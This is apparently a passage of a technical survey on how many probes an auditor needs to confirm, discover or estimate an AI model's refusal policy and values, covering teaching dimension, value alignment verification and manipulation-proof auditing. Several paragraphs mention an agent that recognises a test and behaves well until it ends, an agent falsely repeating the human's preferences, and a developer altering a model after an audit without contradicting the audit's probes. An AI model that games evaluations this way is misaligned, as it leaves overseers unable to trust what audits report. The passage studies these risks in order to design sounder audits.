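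Eight is the minimum, by the same counting argument. Seven answers have only 128 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 256 lists. Choosing probes adaptively doesn't help, and if all the lists are equally likely, no strategy averages fewer than eight. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* gives a similar bound for randomised methods: even one that may be wrong a quarter of the time needs at least $\log_2|C| - 1$ probes, which is seven here.

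Discovering the policy thus takes twice as many probes as confirming it. For a list of seven or eight features, both take eight probes. The discovery test also depends on the candidate class. A model that never refuses would answer all eight probes, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it refuses when all eight features are present. A ninth probe with all eight features would reveal the error.

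An auditor may also want to know whether two models, such as the versions before and after an update, have the same rule, without knowing either rule. According to the survey, checking this takes exactly twice as many probes as discovering one rule, so 16 here.

The gap is far wider for hidden exceptions. If the class contains only the 256 single-exception variants and not the policy itself, its teaching dimension is 1. But finding an unknown exception takes 255 probes in the worst case, because each answer that matches the policy eliminates only one variant.

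### Specifying sets and Hegedüs's bounds

The teaching dimension does not account for these probes because it covers only rules in the class. As long as the model's answers match the policy, the auditor cannot tell the two apart, even though the policy is not a candidate. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) extends the definition to every possible rule, including those outside the class.

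A specifying set for a rule $h$ is a set of probes on which at most one candidate agrees with $h$ throughout. The rule $h$ need not be a candidate. The extended teaching dimension is the size of the smallest specifying set for the hardest $h$:

$$\mathrm{ETD}(C) = \max_{h}\ \min\{\,|S| : \text{at most one } c \in C \text{ agrees with } h \text{ on all of } S\,\}.$$

For example, let $h$ refuse any request that names a dangerous agent *or* asks for actionable steps, which no feature list can express. Suppose one probe has only the first feature and another has only the second. The rule $h$ refuses both, and the only feature list that does the same is the empty one, which refuses everything. These two probes are therefore a specifying set for $h$, even though the surviving candidate is wrong. A request with no features eliminates that candidate, since $h$ answers it. *On Polynomial time Constructions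 of Minimum Height Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Makhoul, 2018) shows that one extra probe is always enough to remove a wrong survivor.

Let $Q(C)$ be the number of probes that the best adaptive procedure needs in the worst case to discover a rule in $C$. Hegedüs's bounds, with the constants that Bshouty and Makhoul give, are

$$\max\bigl(\mathrm{ETD}(C),\ \log_2|C|\bigr)\ \le\ Q(C)\ \le\ \mathrm{ETD}(C) + \frac{\mathrm{ETD}(C)}{\log_2 \mathrm{ETD}(C)}\,\log_2|C|.$$

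The upper bound applies when $\mathrm{ETD}(C)$ is at least 2, and is at most $2\,\mathrm{ETD}(C)\log_2|C| / \log_2\mathrm{ETD}(C)$. Bshouty and Makhoul also credit both bounds to Mikhail Moshkov, who published them in 1982 in work on tests.

The $\log_2|C|$ term in the lower bound comes from the same counting argument as before. For the $\mathrm{ETD}(C)$ term, suppose we give any discovery procedure the answers that the hardest rule $h$ would give. The procedure can stop only when at most one candidate fits. The probes it has sent by then form a specifying set for $h$, so there must be at least $\mathrm{ETD}(C)$ of them.

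The upper bound comes from repeatedly guessing a rule and checking it against the model. The auditor guesses the majority rule of the version space, which treats each request the way most of the remaining candidates do. This rule may not be a candidate itself, so the definition has to cover all rules. The auditor then sends the probes in a specifying set for the majority rule, which together act as an equivalence query. If the model's responses match the rule on every probe, at most one candidate is left and the search ends. If a response differs, the auditor eliminates at least half the candidates and starts a new round with the rest. Since each round takes at most $\mathrm{ETD}(C)$ probes, the total is at most about $\mathrm{ETD}(C)\log_2|C|$.

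Sending the probes in a good order improves this to the stated bound. Within a round, the auditor always picks the probe on which the most remaining candidates disagree with the majority rule. Suppose the model first disagrees with the majority rule at the $k$-th probe. Each earlier probe in the round eliminated at least as many candidates as are now left, so at most $1/k$ of the candidates from the start of the round remain. A long round therefore shrinks the version space by more than half, which explains the division by $\log_2\mathrm{ETD}(C)$.

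Here are the numbers for the classes discussed so far:

| Candidate class | Candidates | Confirm the hardest rule | ETD | Discover | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut points on the ladder | 1,024 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| Feature lists | 256 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| Exactly one exception | 256 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 510 |
| At most one exception | 257 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 512 |

In all four, the number of probes needed for discovery equals the lower bound. But Moshkov constructed classes for which this number grows as fast as the upper bound. In *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro prove another upper bound, $\mathrm{ETD}(C)\lceil\ln|C|\rceil$. It is tighter for the ladder (14 instead of 22) and looser for the feature lists (48 instead of 29).

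Finding the best adaptive procedure is NP-hard, and so is finding the smallest specifying set. The usual shortcut is to send whichever probe splits the version space most evenly. In the running example, this produces the eight-probe test, because a request that lacks one feature splits the lists 128 to 128. Moshkov proved that the shortcut needs at most $\ln|C|$ times as many probes as the best procedure. Bshouty and Makhoul add that the factor is also at most $(\ln 2)(\mathrm{ETD}(C)+1)$, which is about 2 for the ladder. But the auditor's computer has to go through all the candidates, which is easy for 256 rules but impossible for $2^{256}$.

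### When adaptive choice hardly helps

Binary search works on the ladder because each answer shows which way to go next. With two scales, the auditor can lose this guidance. Suppose two scores place each request at a point on a plane, and each candidate model refuses everything on one side of a straight line (a half-plane). If 1,000 requests lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the candidates include a model that refuses all 1,000 and, for each request, a model that answers only that one.

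Each refusal eliminates only one of these 1,000 rivals and doesn't help the auditor choose which to test next. The auditor therefore needs all 1,000 probes, in any order, to establish that the model refuses everything. Straight lines can divide the circle in only 999,002 ways, so the counting argument alone gives a lower bound of just 20 probes.

Tolerating some errors reduces the number of probes needed, but only up to a point. The circle can be divided into 100 slices of ten neighbouring requests, and a line can cut off any one slice. An auditor who wants to guarantee an error rate below 0.5% therefore still has to send a probe into every slice.

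Finding the first exception takes nearly all the probes. If the auditor has one request from the circle that the model refuses and one that it answers, the boundary must cross each of the two arcs between them once. Two binary searches locate both crossings in at most 19 probes.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) recounts Sanjoy Dasgupta's 2005 finding that classes differ greatly in how much they gain from adaptive choice. Adaptive choice needs exponentially fewer labels than random choice to learn a threshold, but in the worst case it needs essentially as many to learn an interval, where the model would refuse only a band of rungs on the ladder. Most classes that interest learning theorists behave like intervals.

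Hanneke and Yang explain much of the difference with the star number. This is the largest number of requests for which the class contains one rule and, for each request, another rule that disagrees with the first on that request and agrees with it on all the others. The star number is 2 for the ladder and 1,000 for half-planes on the circle.

The comparison changes if refusals and answers take different amounts of work to process. Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2013), in *Auditing*, count only the queries that come back negative, because in fraud detection, their motivating example, only investigations of honest transactions are wasted. An auditor of refusals might likewise count only the answers, since anyone can recognise a refusal at a glance but an expert may have to read an answer. On the ladder, the auditor can then start at the top and work down until the model first answers. This requires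 one expert reading instead of as many as ten, though the auditor may have to send all 1,023 requests.

The saving can be much larger with $d$ scales. If the model answers everything inside a box and refuses everything outside it, the expert has to read at most $2d$ answers when the auditor scans inwards along each scale. Under the ordinary count, the auditor may have to probe every request in the collection. If the model instead refuses what is inside the box, then for some collections the expert has to read an answer to every request.

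### When the candidate class is unknown

So far the auditor has always known the candidate class, if not the rule. The class matters even when checking a known policy. Requests close to the policy's boundary should be informative, but *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows that which requests are close depends on the class.

In their example, restated for an audit, every request has a score on several scales, and the model refuses when its score on one particular scale exceeds a threshold. The auditor doesn't know which scale the model uses. The policy is to refuse requests whose scores are all positive and answer those whose scores are all negative, and there are no mixed requests. With three scales, the requests to refuse are:

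| Request | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each has a mirror image with the signs reversed, which the model should answer.

If the model uses scale 1, A and its mirror image are the two requests nearest the boundary, so a model that handles both correctly handles all six correctly. But a model that uses scale 2 with a threshold of 1.5 also passes this test, because it refuses A and answers A's mirror image, even though it wrongly answers B. Only a test with all six requests works for every scale. With 100 possible scales, the auditor would need 200 probes, or just two if they knew which scale the model used.

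Dasgupta and colleagues' remedy is to let the teacher interact with the student. In each round, the student returns a complete classifier that fits the examples so far, and the teacher tests it on every available request. Each request starts with the same small weight. The teacher repeatedly doubles the weights of the misclassified requests until those weights sum to at least 1. A request becomes a teaching example once its weight passes a threshold that the teacher drew at random at the start. Requests that the student keeps getting wrong are therefore likely to become teaching examples.

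The teacher does not need to know the class. If the smallest teaching set has $t$ examples, there are $m$ requests and the class has $N$ rules, the expected number of teaching examples is at most

$$\bigl(1 + t\log_2(2m)\bigr)\bigl(\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. In one experiment with 4,000 data points in crescent shapes, 19 examples were enough to bring a support vector machine within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000.

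This helps a developer retraining a model more than it helps an auditor. The procedure reduces the number of teaching examples but tests every request in every round, and an auditor's probes correspond to those tests. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that a teacher who doesn't know the class must test or teach every request, since any request left out could be a hidden exception.

An auditor who can narrow the possibilities to $k$ classes can combine the teaching sets for all of them, which takes at most $k$ times as many probes as the largest set. Writing new requests may reduce the number of probes much more. The example with the scales is hard because every request is positive on all scales or negative on all of them, so no probe can show which scale matters. If the auditor can write requests that score very high on half the scales and very low on the rest, each response rules out half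 the remaining scales. With 100 scales, seven such probes identify the one the model uses and two more check its threshold, for a total of nine instead of 200. This works only if the model uses a single scale and the auditor can write sensible requests with such mismatched scores.

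## A short test of an agent's values

The candidates so far have been refusal rules, but a model can also refuse because of its more general values. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum looked for a short test of values, which they call a "driver's test", that a person could give to any robot or software agent. Their candidate class is infinite because it contains every reward function the agent might be maximising, but a finite test can still work because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

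The work grew out of machine teaching, where a teacher picks demonstrations from which a learner infers a reward function, much as a teaching set singles out a rule. A tester instead examines an agent that already has its values and learns nothing from the questions. The test should pass every agent that behaves well, even if its rewards differ from the tester's. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this problem "machine testing" in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

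### What counts as passing

The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and collects a reward in each state. A reward that arrives one step later counts for less, by a factor $\gamma$. A plan $\pi$ specifies what the agent does in every state (the field's usual word is "policy"). Let $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ be the total that the plan collects from state $s$ onwards, as measured by the human's reward function $R$, and let $V^{*}_R(s)$ be the most that any plan could collect. The agent is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if

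$$V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Exact alignment is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. The agent's own rewards don't appear in the definition, so they matter only through its behaviour.

The tester wants the smallest set of questions $T$ that keeps two kinds of error within limits:

$$\min_T |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \Pr[\pi \text{ passes } T] \le \delta_{\text{fpr}} & \text{for every misaligned } \pi,\\ \Pr[\pi \text{ fails } T] \le \delta_{\text{fnr}} & \text{for every aligned } \pi. \end{cases}$$

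A false positive is now a misaligned agent that passes, and a false negative is an aligned agent that fails. Both error rates need a limit, because a test with no questions could avoid false negatives by passing every agent, or avoid false positives by failing every agent.

### From best actions to half-spaces

To derive an exact test, Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward function $R'$. They also assume that the human's reward function $R$ and the agent's $R'$ are weighted sums of the same features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ and $R'(s) = w' \cdot \phi(s)$, and that the tester knows $w$.

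Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the human's best plan. The human values that course of action at $w \cdot \Phi(s,a)$. If $a$ is the best action in $s$ and $b$ is a worse one, the agent's weights rank them the same way when

$$w' \cdot \bigl(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\bigr) > 0.$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. All these half-spaces overlap in a region that Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. If every state has a single best action, the polytope contains exactly the weights for which the human's best plan is also the agent's only best plan. This holds because a plan is optimal whenever no change to a single action would improve it.

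A large environment produces thousands of inequalities, most of them redundant. To check one, the tester uses linear programming to search for weights that violate it while satisfying all the others. If no such weights exist, the tester drops the inequality. The remaining inequalities define the faces of the polytope and make up the test.

The number of questions depends on what the agent can report. If it can report its reward weights, the tester needs only one question. If it can report its reward for any given state, the tester needs to ask about as many states as there are features, which is enough to solve for the weights. If it can only compare options, the tester asks which of two courses of action it prefers, once for each remaining inequality.

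### Two questions on an island

One test environment is a grid representing an island. The human's reward is +50 for the green goal, −1 for each white cell of land and −50 for each blue cell of water. Brown and colleagues show that two preference questions are enough to verify exact alignment here. The first checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the second checks that it would rather visit white cells than blue ones.

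The arithmetic is simplest without discounting. Let the agent's weights be $x$ for a white cell and $y$ for a blue one. Every route in these comparisons ends at the goal, so the goal's weight cancels. An agent that prefers a short route of white cells to a longer one must have $x < 0$. Wherever the human's best route avoids one blue cell by crossing $k$ white ones, the agent must also have $kx > y$.

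Suppose the longest such detour on the island has five white cells. Since $x$ is negative, $5x > y$ already implies $3x > y$, so shorter detours add nothing and linear programming removes them. That leaves $x < 0$ and $5x > y$. With only two weights in play, the polytope is a wedge, which never has more than two sides. (Discounting subtracts the same amount from both weights, $1-\gamma$ times the goal's weight, so there are still only two.)

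| Agent | White | Blue | Prefers the shorter dry route | Prefers five white cells to one blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the human's rewards | −1 | −50 | yes | yes |
| Mildly dislikes water | −1 | −6 | yes | yes |
| Hates walking | −10 | −45 | yes | no |
| Enjoys walking | 2 | −50 | no | yes |

The agent with a mild penalty for water rightly passes, because on this island it does exactly what the human wants. It would wade on an island where staying dry meant crossing seven white cells, because its penalty would be 7 for those cells and only 6 for the water.

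### Asking only for actions

If an agent can't compare routes, a tester can still ask what it would do in a given state, but the answers can't verify exact alignment in general. Each half-space is based on the assumption that the agent will go on to follow the human's best plan, but a real agent chooses with its own later actions in mind. For example, an agent that heads north at the edge of a lake may be planning to walk around it or to wade across one cell further up. An agent that is indifferent to everything is even harder to catch, because any action counts as rational for it. It may give the right action in every state the tester asks about and the wrong one elsewhere.

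Brown and colleagues compared three heuristics for choosing which states to test. The critical-states heuristic selects states where the best action is better than the average action by more than a threshold. The set-cover heuristic, from earlier work by Brown and Niekum on teaching, finds a small set of demonstrations that would teach the human's reward and tests the agent in the states they pass through. The polytope heuristic selects the states that produced the inequalities left after pruning.

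In randomly generated gridworlds, the critical-states test needed the most questions, and its accuracy depended on tuning the threshold carefully. It selects states only by how bad a mistake there would be, so it can test the same trade-off many times. The other heuristics account for which inequalities a state tests, which avoids much of this repetition.

In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the gridworld experiments. They added more actions and used rewards that are not linear in the features, and still found high accuracy with few errors of either kind. Their results suggest that the heuristics still work when rewards are somewhat nonlinear, at least in small grids.

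A refusal probe is also a question about a single action, but the main objection doesn't apply in a one-turn exchange because the model has no later actions to plan. If the model refuses whenever a weighted sum of features is high enough, each probe gives an inequality in its weights. The inequalities left after pruning correspond to the unique smallest teaching set that Anthony and colleagues found for linearly separable rules. The objection does apply to agents that work over many steps, because a harmless first action may be the start of a harmful plan.

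### When nobody can write down the human's reward

Few people could state the weights of their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and each answer restricts the possible weights to a half-space. Linear programming is then used to remove comparisons whose half-spaces are redundant. The agent passes if it answers the remaining comparisons as the person did.

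The experiments used a driving simulator, where position and speed vary continuously, so nobody could list every state. One test used only six of 100 preferences elicited from a simulated person and classified every agent correctly. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is far too low to approve an agent for driving.

Pruning may make human mistakes more damaging. Suppose a person whose true rewards are $x = -1$ for a white cell and $y = -50$ for a blue cell says by mistake that they would rather cross 60 white cells than one blue cell. This gives the inequality $60x > y$, which makes the correct inequality, $5x > y$, redundant. Linear programming then discards the correct inequality and keeps the mistaken one. An agent with exactly this person's rewards would fail the test, because its total reward would be −60 for crossing the white cells and −50 for crossing the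 blue one.

A test can fail a good agent even when its answer key is correct. The human would rather cross one blue cell and 20 white ones (−70) than two blue cells (−100). The agent that mildly dislikes water would rather cross the two blue cells (−12) than the one blue and 20 white (−26), although on the original island it would never take either route. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward strictly more than unlimited demonstrations of the best behaviour. A teacher wants to narrow down the reward as far as possible, but a tester who asks about routes that no good agent would take will fail agents that behave well.

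Later work on learning rewards may help with both unknown weights and mistaken answers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task, derives the terms of a linear reward, and narrows the possible weights with preference questions. The method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) is meant to learn the right reward even if some of the person's answers are false and nobody knows which. It also allows the reward to be a neural network.

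### Two environments that stand for all the others

An agent can pass a test of its values in one environment and fail in another, and asking more questions about the first environment may not help. Larian and colleagues prove that if the second environment allows comparisons between features that the first does not, even unlimited feedback from the first cannot rule out every wrong reward.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment avoids this problem. The tester can use just two environments to verify $\varepsilon$-value alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and human reward but differ in how actions lead from one state to another.

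The test works by offering the agent gambles. The tester first rescales the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, which makes a white cell on the island worth 0.49. In every state except the best and the worst, the agent can either stay forever or enter a lottery that sends it to the best state forever with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. An agent that shares the human's values leaves a white cell for the lottery only when $p$ is above 0.49. The tester sets $p$ slightly above the human's value for each state in one environment, so that an aligned agent always gambles, and slightly below it in the other, so that an aligned agent never does.

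If the agent behaves correctly in both, its rescaled reward for every state is within a small margin $\eta$ of the human's. The human then loses at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ on the same scale from the agent's behaviour, however the environment works. The agent that mildly dislikes water fails this test. If it values the goal at +50, a white cell is worth only about 0.09 to it on this scale, so it takes the gamble at 48%, when the human would stay put.

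The number in the theorem is a number of environments, and the tester has to see what the agent does in every state of both. This is impossible in practice for a language model whose states are whole conversations.

A more practical option is to choose carefully from the available environments. Larian and colleagues use greedy set cover to pick environments that together produce every available inequality, and then to pick feedback within them. In 6×6 gridworlds, a learner taught this way lost no reward in unseen environments, while a learner given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback lost some. The method used about four to seven environments on average, depending on the type of feedback. The experiments tested teaching, but a tester could choose environments the same way.

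### Language models as rational agents

The exact test depends heavily on the assumption that the agent maximises a fixed reward. Brown and colleagues need so few questions because a rational agent's behaviour in one state is linked to its behaviour in all the others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that, without such restrictions, checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures.

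Language models partly fit this description. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports on seven models that chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, such as countries and policies. A single utility ranking for each model and domain predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports few preference cycles, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. However, adding options changed how the models chose between the original ones, which shouldn't happen if each option has a fixed value.

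Other tests give less support to the assumption. If a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, and its choices come from one ranking plus random noise, it should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset tested. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies the statements that models choose between and finds their values less coherent than earlier work suggested.

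These findings could both hold, because a ranking can predict most choices and still be wrong about close ones. That would be a problem for short tests, because the questions left after pruning mark the boundary between aligned and misaligned rewards, and some of them will be close for an aligned agent whose weights are near that boundary.

### Shared features and truthful answers

Even a perfectly rational agent can mislead the tester if it cares about a feature that is not on the list. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people with dogs but never include a dog alone. A car that learned to stop only for a person with a dog would fit the data as well as one that learned to stop for a person or a dog alone, and no question about people with dogs would distinguish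 the two.

Mahmud and colleagues have the agent explain its reward for a situation by reporting how much each feature contributes. A low weight on "dog" exposes the fault without anyone having to create the missing situation. They object that value alignment verification can't check behaviour in novel situations and can't repair the faults it finds. The two-environment theorem removes the objection about novelty if the tester can build environments and knows the right features. Their objection about repair stands, because the test only detects misalignment. However, their method computes its explanations from the agent's reward function, which an auditor who can only send requests doesn't have.

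Brown and colleagues suggest that people could address the problem of mismatched features by teaching the agent the relevant features before the test. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a step in this direction. The robot estimates which features a person's demonstrations leave unclear, such as the distance to a laptop, then tells the person and asks for more demonstrations. This works for features the robot can already represent, but it doesn't reveal features that nobody has thought of.

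Preference questions also require truthful answers. An agent that knows what the human prefers can repeat it, and the proofs don't cover this case because they assume honesty. Stated preferences can be a poor guide even when the agent isn't trying to deceive. The seven models with such orderly rankings also showed a gap between those preferences and their behaviour. Watching what the agent does is safer, but it has the same limits as asking about actions, and an agent that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

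### Inferring a language model's reward

The closest application to language models gives up strict rationality. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compared base models with versions that they had trained to write less toxic text. For each prompt, they took one completion from each version and treated the pair as evidence that the trained model prefers its own. Under a candidate reward with weights $\theta$, the probability of this preference is

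$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi}},$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two completions' features and $\alpha$ sets how consistent the choices are. A surprising choice makes a candidate less likely but doesn't eliminate it, so the audit produces a probability distribution over rewards in place of a polytope.

The inferred reward scored the trained model's completion higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate task, where the models were trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% for both. These scores are modest, given that Bou and colleagues had trained the models on a known reward.

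Updating the distribution over five rounds of data made it far narrower than a single round did, but did not improve accuracy on the 1B model's pairs, which was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five. A distribution usually narrows as data accumulate, even when the assumed form of the reward is wrong. The extra rounds did help when Bou and colleagues used the inferred rewards to train a model. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments, whereas rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and about as large a drop in toxicity as the true reward.

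Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that weak features can hide what matters. Their features also come from the model's internal representations, so an auditor of a closed model would need a different encoder. The audit does not select the most informative pairs, so it is not short in the way a driver's test is. They leave that selection to future work.

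## Estimating one property and guarding against manipulation

An auditor often needs only one number, such as how much more often a model refuses harmless requests in Welsh than in English, rather than a full account of the model's values or refusal boundary. Many different boundaries give the same number, so an auditor can sometimes estimate it with far fewer probes than it takes to find the boundary. But the number can change after the audit while the model's answers to the audit's probes all stay the same, and guarding against this can take far more probes.

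Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied both problems. A regulator audits a company whose model $h$ makes yes-or-no decisions, for example about loans. The regulator knows the candidate class but not which member of it the company uses, and can send the model any application and see the decision. The aim is to estimate the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' chances of a positive decision, to within a margin $\varepsilon$:

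$$\mu(h) = \Pr[h(x)=1 \mid A=1] - \Pr[h(x)=1 \mid A=0].$$

Here $A$ is the applicant's group. Yan and Zhang assume that the regulator knows the distribution of applications, and so can calculate $\mu$ for any candidate.

The paper does not discuss refusals. To apply it to them, let the groups be two kinds of request and let $h(x)=1$ mean that the model refuses $x$, so that $\mu$ is the gap in refusal rates. All the refusal examples below adapt the paper in this way. The algorithms also work for other properties that depend only on the model and the set of inputs, such as an overall refusal rate.

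### Random probes and better ones

The obvious method is to draw requests at random from each group and compare the refusal rates. Estimating the gap between the rates to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ probes, which is on the order of 400 for a margin of 5 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$). The constant depends on how sure the auditor wants to be, and 95% confidence requires about 770 probes per group when both refusal rates are near one half. Random sampling needs no candidate class, and the number of probes does not grow with the model's complexity.

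An auditor who knows the class can do much better. Suppose the model follows one of the 256 feature lists in the running example, and the auditor wants to know whether it refuses more often when a request is not in English (feature 6). The auditor sends one request in English that has all seven other features. If the model refuses, feature 6 is not on its list, so language does not affect its decision and the gap is exactly zero. The answer still fits 128 rules, but the auditor needed only one probe to settle this question, compared with four to confirm the policy and eight to discover it.

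If the model answers, feature 6 is on the list. Assuming every combination of features is equally common, the gap could then be anything from 1, if the list has no other features, down to $1/128$, if it has all eight. Determining the gap takes up to seven more probes, one for each other feature.

Yan and Zhang call such a probe set a $(\mu,\varepsilon)$-specifying set. All candidates that agree with a given rule on these probes must have values of the property $\mu$ within $2\varepsilon$ of one another. There may be any number of such candidates, whereas Hegedüs's specifying sets leave at most one.

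### Changing the model after the audit

Suppose a model answers every English-language request but might answer or refuse any combination of 800 harmless requests in Welsh. The auditor sends 400 of the Welsh requests, chosen at random, and the model answers them all. The auditor reports a gap of zero between the two languages, which is accurate if the model would also answer the other 400.

The developer then changes the model so that it refuses the other 400, and the gap is now one half. If the auditor sends the original probes again, the model gives the same answers. This is Yan and Zhang's example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They take a group of $2/\varepsilon^2$ applicants and a class that can label them in any way, and show that a company can move the gap by up to one half without contradicting the audit.

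They call an audit $\varepsilon$-manipulation-proof if its estimate $\hat\mu$ is right for every candidate that would have given the same answers. If $V$ is the version space after the audit, this means

$$\max_{h \in V} |\mu(h) - \hat\mu| \le \varepsilon.$$

The single English probe meets this standard when the model refuses it. The developer may switch to any of the 128 remaining rules, and the gap stays at zero.

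Their Example 4.1 shows that this guarantee can require far more queries than an accurate estimate. One group contains a single item that every candidate labels negative, the other contains $n$ items that a candidate may label in any way, and the margin is $1/4$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 24 random queries are enough for an accurate estimate with 90% probability, however large $n$ is. But each item the auditor leaves out could take either label, so a manipulation-proof audit has to cover about half of them. With 10,000 requests, that means about 5,000 probes instead of 24.

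The same setting shows why random choice matters. If an auditor's procedure uses no randomness, anyone who knows it can work out which requests it would send to a model that refuses nothing. A second model could answer those requests and refuse the rest. The procedure would give both models the same estimate, but if it probed fewer than half the requests, their gaps would differ by more than one half. Without randomness, an auditor therefore needs about $n/2$ probes even if the estimate only has to be accurate.

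### The audit as a game

To find the fewest probes that guarantee a manipulation-proof estimate, Yan and Zhang describe the audit as a game. The auditor picks a request. An opponent picks the answer, which must agree with at least one remaining candidate. The game ends when all the remaining candidates have values of $\mu$ within $2\varepsilon$ of one another, and the auditor reports the midpoint. The auditor wants a short game and the opponent a long one. If both play perfectly from version space $V$, the number of rounds is

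$$\mathrm{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the values of } \mu \text{ in } V \text{ span at most } 2\varepsilon,\\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \mathrm{Cost}(V_{x,y}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $V_{x,y}$ contains the members of $V$ that give answer $y$ to request $x$. The worst-case search for an unknown boundary follows the same recursion, except that it goes on until one rule is left.

Suppose this game is played on the ladder of 1,023 requests, where $\mu$ is the share of the ladder that the model refuses and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each probe halves the set of possible cuts, which also halves the range of $\mu$. The range is 0.124 after three probes and 0.062 after four, which is below the permitted 0.1. Four probes are therefore enough to estimate the refusal rate to within 0.05, while finding the exact cut takes ten and a random sample takes hundreds.

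No procedure without randomness can guarantee the result in fewer than $\mathrm{Cost}$ probes. Yan and Zhang also show that $\mathrm{Cost}$ is at most of order $\ln|C|/\varepsilon^2$ for a candidate class $C$, which is the random baseline times a logarithm. The bound holds because some set of this size gives every candidate a gap within $\varepsilon$ of its true gap. Two candidates that agree on the set have the same gap there, so their true gaps differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The logarithm is 5.5 for the 256 feature lists, but it is 555 for the $2^{800}$ ways of treating 800 Welsh requests, where the bound exceeds the number of requests that exist.

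Playing the game perfectly is usually impossible in practice. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating $\mathrm{Cost}$ to within a factor of $0.3\ln|C|$ is intractable under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They do this by reducing set cover, the same problem that made small teaching sets hard to find, to auditing.

Like the search behind Hegedüs's upper bound, their practical algorithm repeatedly guesses a rule and checks it, but it tests only what matters for the property:

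1. A learning algorithm proposes a rule based on the answers so far.
2. The auditor's computer starts with an empty set of probes and looks for the two candidates with the highest and lowest values of $\mu$ among those that agree with the proposed rule on the set.
3. If the two values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, the computer uses the weighting method of Dasgupta and colleagues to add requests on which either candidate departs from the proposed rule. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the values are close enough. The set is then a property-specifying set for the proposed rule.
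4. The auditor sends these probes to the model. If every answer matches the proposed rule, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two values. Otherwise the learning algorithm receives the counterexample and proposes a new rule.

The computer never has to list all the candidates, because it needs only a routine that finds the best-fitting candidate under constraints. If the learning algorithm makes at most $M$ mistakes and there are $m$ possible requests, the number of probes is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of order

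$$\mathrm{Cost}(C)\cdot M \cdot \log\frac{|C|\,M}{\delta}\cdot \log m.$$

This guarantee is loose for small problems. On the ladder, with $M = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression is over 3,000, although there are only 1,023 requests to send.

The algorithm did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Yan and Zhang trained logistic regression models on two datasets, one about criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and one about students' exam results, and allowed each audit between 20 and 120 queries. At every budget, the algorithm left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or a standard active learning method. Its estimates did not consistently have the lowest average error, so an auditor who only wants to know the present gap has less reason to use it.

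Knowing the class also helps less as the class grows. For linear classifiers with $d$ features and normally distributed inputs, Yan and Zhang prove that the minimum number of queries for an accurate estimate is about the smaller of $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and many more than 400 features, random sampling is about as good as any other method. They prove a similar worst-case limit for any class with a VC dimension of at least 1,600.

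### Models flexible enough to fit any answers

A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, which is the worst case for a manipulation-proof audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out what an auditor can still guarantee if the candidate class contains every possible rule. If the audit covers a share $s_1$ of one group and $s_0$ of the other, the gaps that remain possible span a range of exactly

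$$2 - (s_1 + s_0).$$

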